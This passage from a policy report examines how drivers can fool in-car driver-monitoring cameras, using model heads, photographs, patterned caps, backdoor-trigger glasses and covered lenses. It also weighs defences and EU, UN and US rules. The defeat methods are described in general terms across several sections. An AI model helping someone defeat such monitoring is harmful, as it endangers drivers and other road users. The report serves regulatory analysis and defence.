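A car could use the stricter combination to sound a chime but require the sensors to agree before it brakes to a stop. This would also limit the alarms an attacker can induce, because a hidden object that makes the driver's eyes look closed would not affect whether the car detects hands on the wheel.

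### Detecting a blocked lens

Software can detect a covered camera by looking for an image that is uniformly dark or bright, has little detail, or contains no face while someone is driving. The hard part is choosing how long to wait before reporting a cover, because a hand crosses the camera's view in a second, while a hat or a medical mask can hide part of the face for the whole journey.

The European distraction rule sets a low minimum, because the only lasting obstruction the European Commission specifies is one that blocks all light from the sensor. A pale cover close to the lens might not count, because it could reflect the camera's own infrared light back into the sensor. When the system temporarily cannot see enough of the face, the manufacturer may explain the limitation in written information instead of providing a warning.

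UNECE's regulation is stricter. If a blocked sensor affects safe operation, a Level 2 system must respond and safely end the assistance that depends on that sensor. If the car only temporarily loses track of where the driver is looking, assistance may continue as long as it does not take the car out of its lane. This spares drivers in sunglasses an abrupt handover, but it also lets someone who deliberately blocks the camera for a short time keep assistance running for a while.

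### Training against computed patterns

In the standard form of adversarial training, the developer looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the model's error. The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within a set $\Delta$ chosen by the developer, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. Protection against changes outside that set is not assured, so a model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bold pattern on a cap.

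In driver monitoring, adversarial training barely helped Alparslan and Kim's eye-closure models but worked well for Vitorino and colleagues' heartbeat models. Neither study tested attacks that used a printed object. The main drawbacks of adversarial training are extra computation and, often, lower accuracy on ordinary images, which could affect any driver.

Adversarial training does not help against a dummy head, because the perception model makes no error that training could correct. Backdoors also need a separate defence, such as the detector in *SecureGaze*.

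### Why does authentication fail against an object in view?

In an authenticated link, the camera and the computer share a secret key. For each image $x_i$, the camera calculates a short tag

$$t_i=\mathrm{MAC}_k(i,x_i)$$

from the key $k$, the image and its number $i$. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the tags differ. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a false image. Replaying an old image also fails, because its number is out of date. This would stop the image replacement demonstrated on the experimental Kia.

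The tag does not stop a driver who hangs a model head in front of the lens, because $x_i$ is then a genuine picture of a model head. The camera computes the correct tag, and the computer correctly verifies that nobody altered the picture on the way. The tag also does not stop attacks that use a photograph, a patterned cap, or glasses that trigger a backdoor. Encrypting the link would not help either, because encryption only hides the picture from others on the network.

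Authentication also fails against an intruder who controls the computer that checks the tags. If radio interference corrupts the image inside the sensor, the corrupted image still gets a valid tag. If the interference damages frames on the cable, the computer rejects them, but the attacker has still deprived it of the camera's images. Unlike liveness detection, authentication cannot mistake an unusual face for a fake, because checking a tag does not involve interpreting the image.

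### What does the European mandate test?

The mandate applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The limits for looking down are 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h and 6 seconds from 20 km/h, and each may be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared.

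The approval test uses a cooperative driver. The driver first looks attentive for at least 15 seconds, then stares at a set point, such as a knee, the gear lever or the central display, until the car gives a warning or the time runs out. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, though the manufacturer may allow them. Manufacturers must separately provide evidence that the system works, within its declared limitations, for a representative part of the driving population.

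The test tolerates some misses. A car fails only if it misses the same point three times, once in the main test and twice in re-tests. Suppose that a system misses 20% of long looks at random and the authority tests one point in each of 14 zones at two speeds. The chance of passing is

$$\left(1-0.2^3\right)^{28}\approx0.80$$

The Commission allows re-tests because judging human behaviour always involves uncertainty. Re-tests are reasonable when the driver is honest, but a pass is little evidence of how the system would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

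The rules explicitly require protection against tampering only for the failure signal. Manufacturers must protect this signal against simple unauthorised changes or provide another way to check that the system works. It must also be possible to check the software's integrity at periodic inspections, where the car's technology permits. This check could expose altered software, but an owner can remove a model head before the inspection. The rules do not require the system to distinguish a real face from a false one.

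The Commission set performance at a level it called "realistic and attainable", because the technology was immature. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) had criticised a draft for setting the requirements too low. The Commission plans further requirements by July 2027 on matters such as repeated short distractions, cognitive distraction and body movement, but it does not list deliberate deception.

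The European approach is spreading. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that UN Regulation 183, which is based on the European rule, was adopted in March 2026 by 35 votes to none.

### Ratings that reward better monitoring

Euro NCAP's ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum, although it cannot ban a car. According to Auto Express, drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points, and driver monitoring is worth 25 from 2026. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* states that the highest ratings require continuous eye and head tracking, and that the car must adjust its assistance systems to the driver's state.

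The scheme also puts more emphasis on people whose faces are hard to read. Smart Eye, which sells monitoring systems, tells carmakers that they must handle sunglasses, masks and facial hair, all of which the European approval test can leave out. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has an appendix on accessories that obscure the face and a test for a system that is not functioning, but none of its test headings concerns a false face.

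The American insurers' institute, IIHS, comes closer to testing a driver who wants to evade monitoring, because its tests include covering the camera lens and obscuring the driver's face, but it does not test fake faces either. Either organisation could add a photograph and a cheap model head to its tests without waiting for a change in the law.

### UN rules on misuse and cybersecurity

Regulation 171 explicitly covers uncooperative drivers. Manufacturers must take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse and against unauthorised changes to software or hardware. A model head doesn't change the software or hardware, but using one is misuse. The press reported on the trade in model heads in June 2026, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable.

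How strictly an approval authority applies this is less certain. The regulation requires an audit and a track or road assessment of foreseeable misuse, but the authority and the manufacturer agree on the scenario. One authority could insist on a test with a false face while another accepts one with an empty seat. The regulation also requires a strategy for detecting disengagement when the driver has given no input for a long time. A request to press a button, for example, would expose a sleeping driver whatever face the camera records, though it would also annoy attentive drivers.

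The rules are still changing. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed standards that permit driver-assistance features that were previously restricted, which ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls risky. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to clarify how systems monitor the driver's state and visual engagement. More capable assistance gives drivers more reason to look away, so weak monitoring would matter more.

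Two other UN regulations cover cybersecurity (R155) and software updates (R156). *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) describes both as binding, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard that manufacturers follow in their engineering. Authenticated links and supplier checks fit naturally into that engineering work. A manufacturer will probably treat a plastic head as a security threat only if its risk analysis counts the owner as an attacker.

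### US plans for impaired drivers

A 2021 US law requires new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The magazine Reason reports that NHTSA missed a 2024 deadline for the detailed rules and now aims to finish them by 2027, after which carmakers would have time to comply. In June 2026 the agency asked for comments on a study of a prototype that would combine data on the driver's gaze and heart-rate variability, the car's lane position and its surroundings.

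Combining these signals would make evasion harder, because a mask cannot hide the car drifting across its lane. The protection would be weaker under Level 2 assistance, which keeps the car in its lane even when the driver is drunk.

The penalty also changes the threat model. European drivers can switch the distraction warning off, but Reason considers it unlikely that US drivers will be allowed to disable impairment detection. If a system wrongly stopped one journey in 1,000, it would strand someone who makes 1,000 journeys a year about once a year. Sober drivers would then have a motive to buy defeat devices. A stranger who could trigger an alarm might also immobilise the car.

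### Who has to comply?

| Rule | Who must comply | Resistance to deliberate deception | Reaches sellers of defeat devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| European distraction warning | Manufacturers | Only for the failure signal | No |
| Euro NCAP and IIHS ratings | Nobody; voluntary | Tests with an obscured face, but no false-face test | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Manufacturers | Required in general terms, with no prescribed false-face test | No |
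| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers | Depends on the manufacturer's risk analysis | No |
| US impairment law | Manufacturers, once the rules exist | Not yet defined | No |

These rules govern the design of cars, so they don't cover someone who sells plastic heads online. Regulation 171 also states that it does not set requirements for drivers. Other laws have to cover sellers and drivers. NHTSA used its power over vehicle equipment against the seller of a steering-wheel weight, and China's top court made drivers criminally liable for evading monitoring. Rules for carmakers may still be more effective against anonymous sellers, who can rename a product before a regulator can contact them.

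### The privacy objection

Stronger monitoring can require more information about the driver. An identity check needs a stored face, and heart-rate data can reveal health information. The European rule forbids the distraction warning from identifying anyone and requires a closed-loop system that keeps only the data it needs. According to Reason magazine, it is unclear how authorities will enforce this. Carscoops reports that privacy advocates see no independent audits, and cites a report that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on external servers.

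Supporters of monitoring can reply that most defences against false faces do not require identification. A camera can measure depth or look for blinks, send the car a single result and delete the image within seconds. Hand and seat sensors reveal even less. This is a good answer to the claim that better monitoring must mean more surveillance, but it does not answer the complaint about enforcement, because drivers cannot see whether images leave the car. Outside inspectors would have to check. The ban on identification also covers the distraction warning but does not automatically cover other functions that use the same camera.

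Crash investigation creates a harder conflict between privacy and detecting deception. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal for crash recorders to store whether the distraction warning was on and the time since the last warning. These data would reveal little about the driver, but if a model head had fooled the system, they would show only that the system was working and had issued no recent warning. A stored image, like those from the two Fords that the NTSB investigated, would be better evidence, but it would also record the face of every honest driver who crashes.
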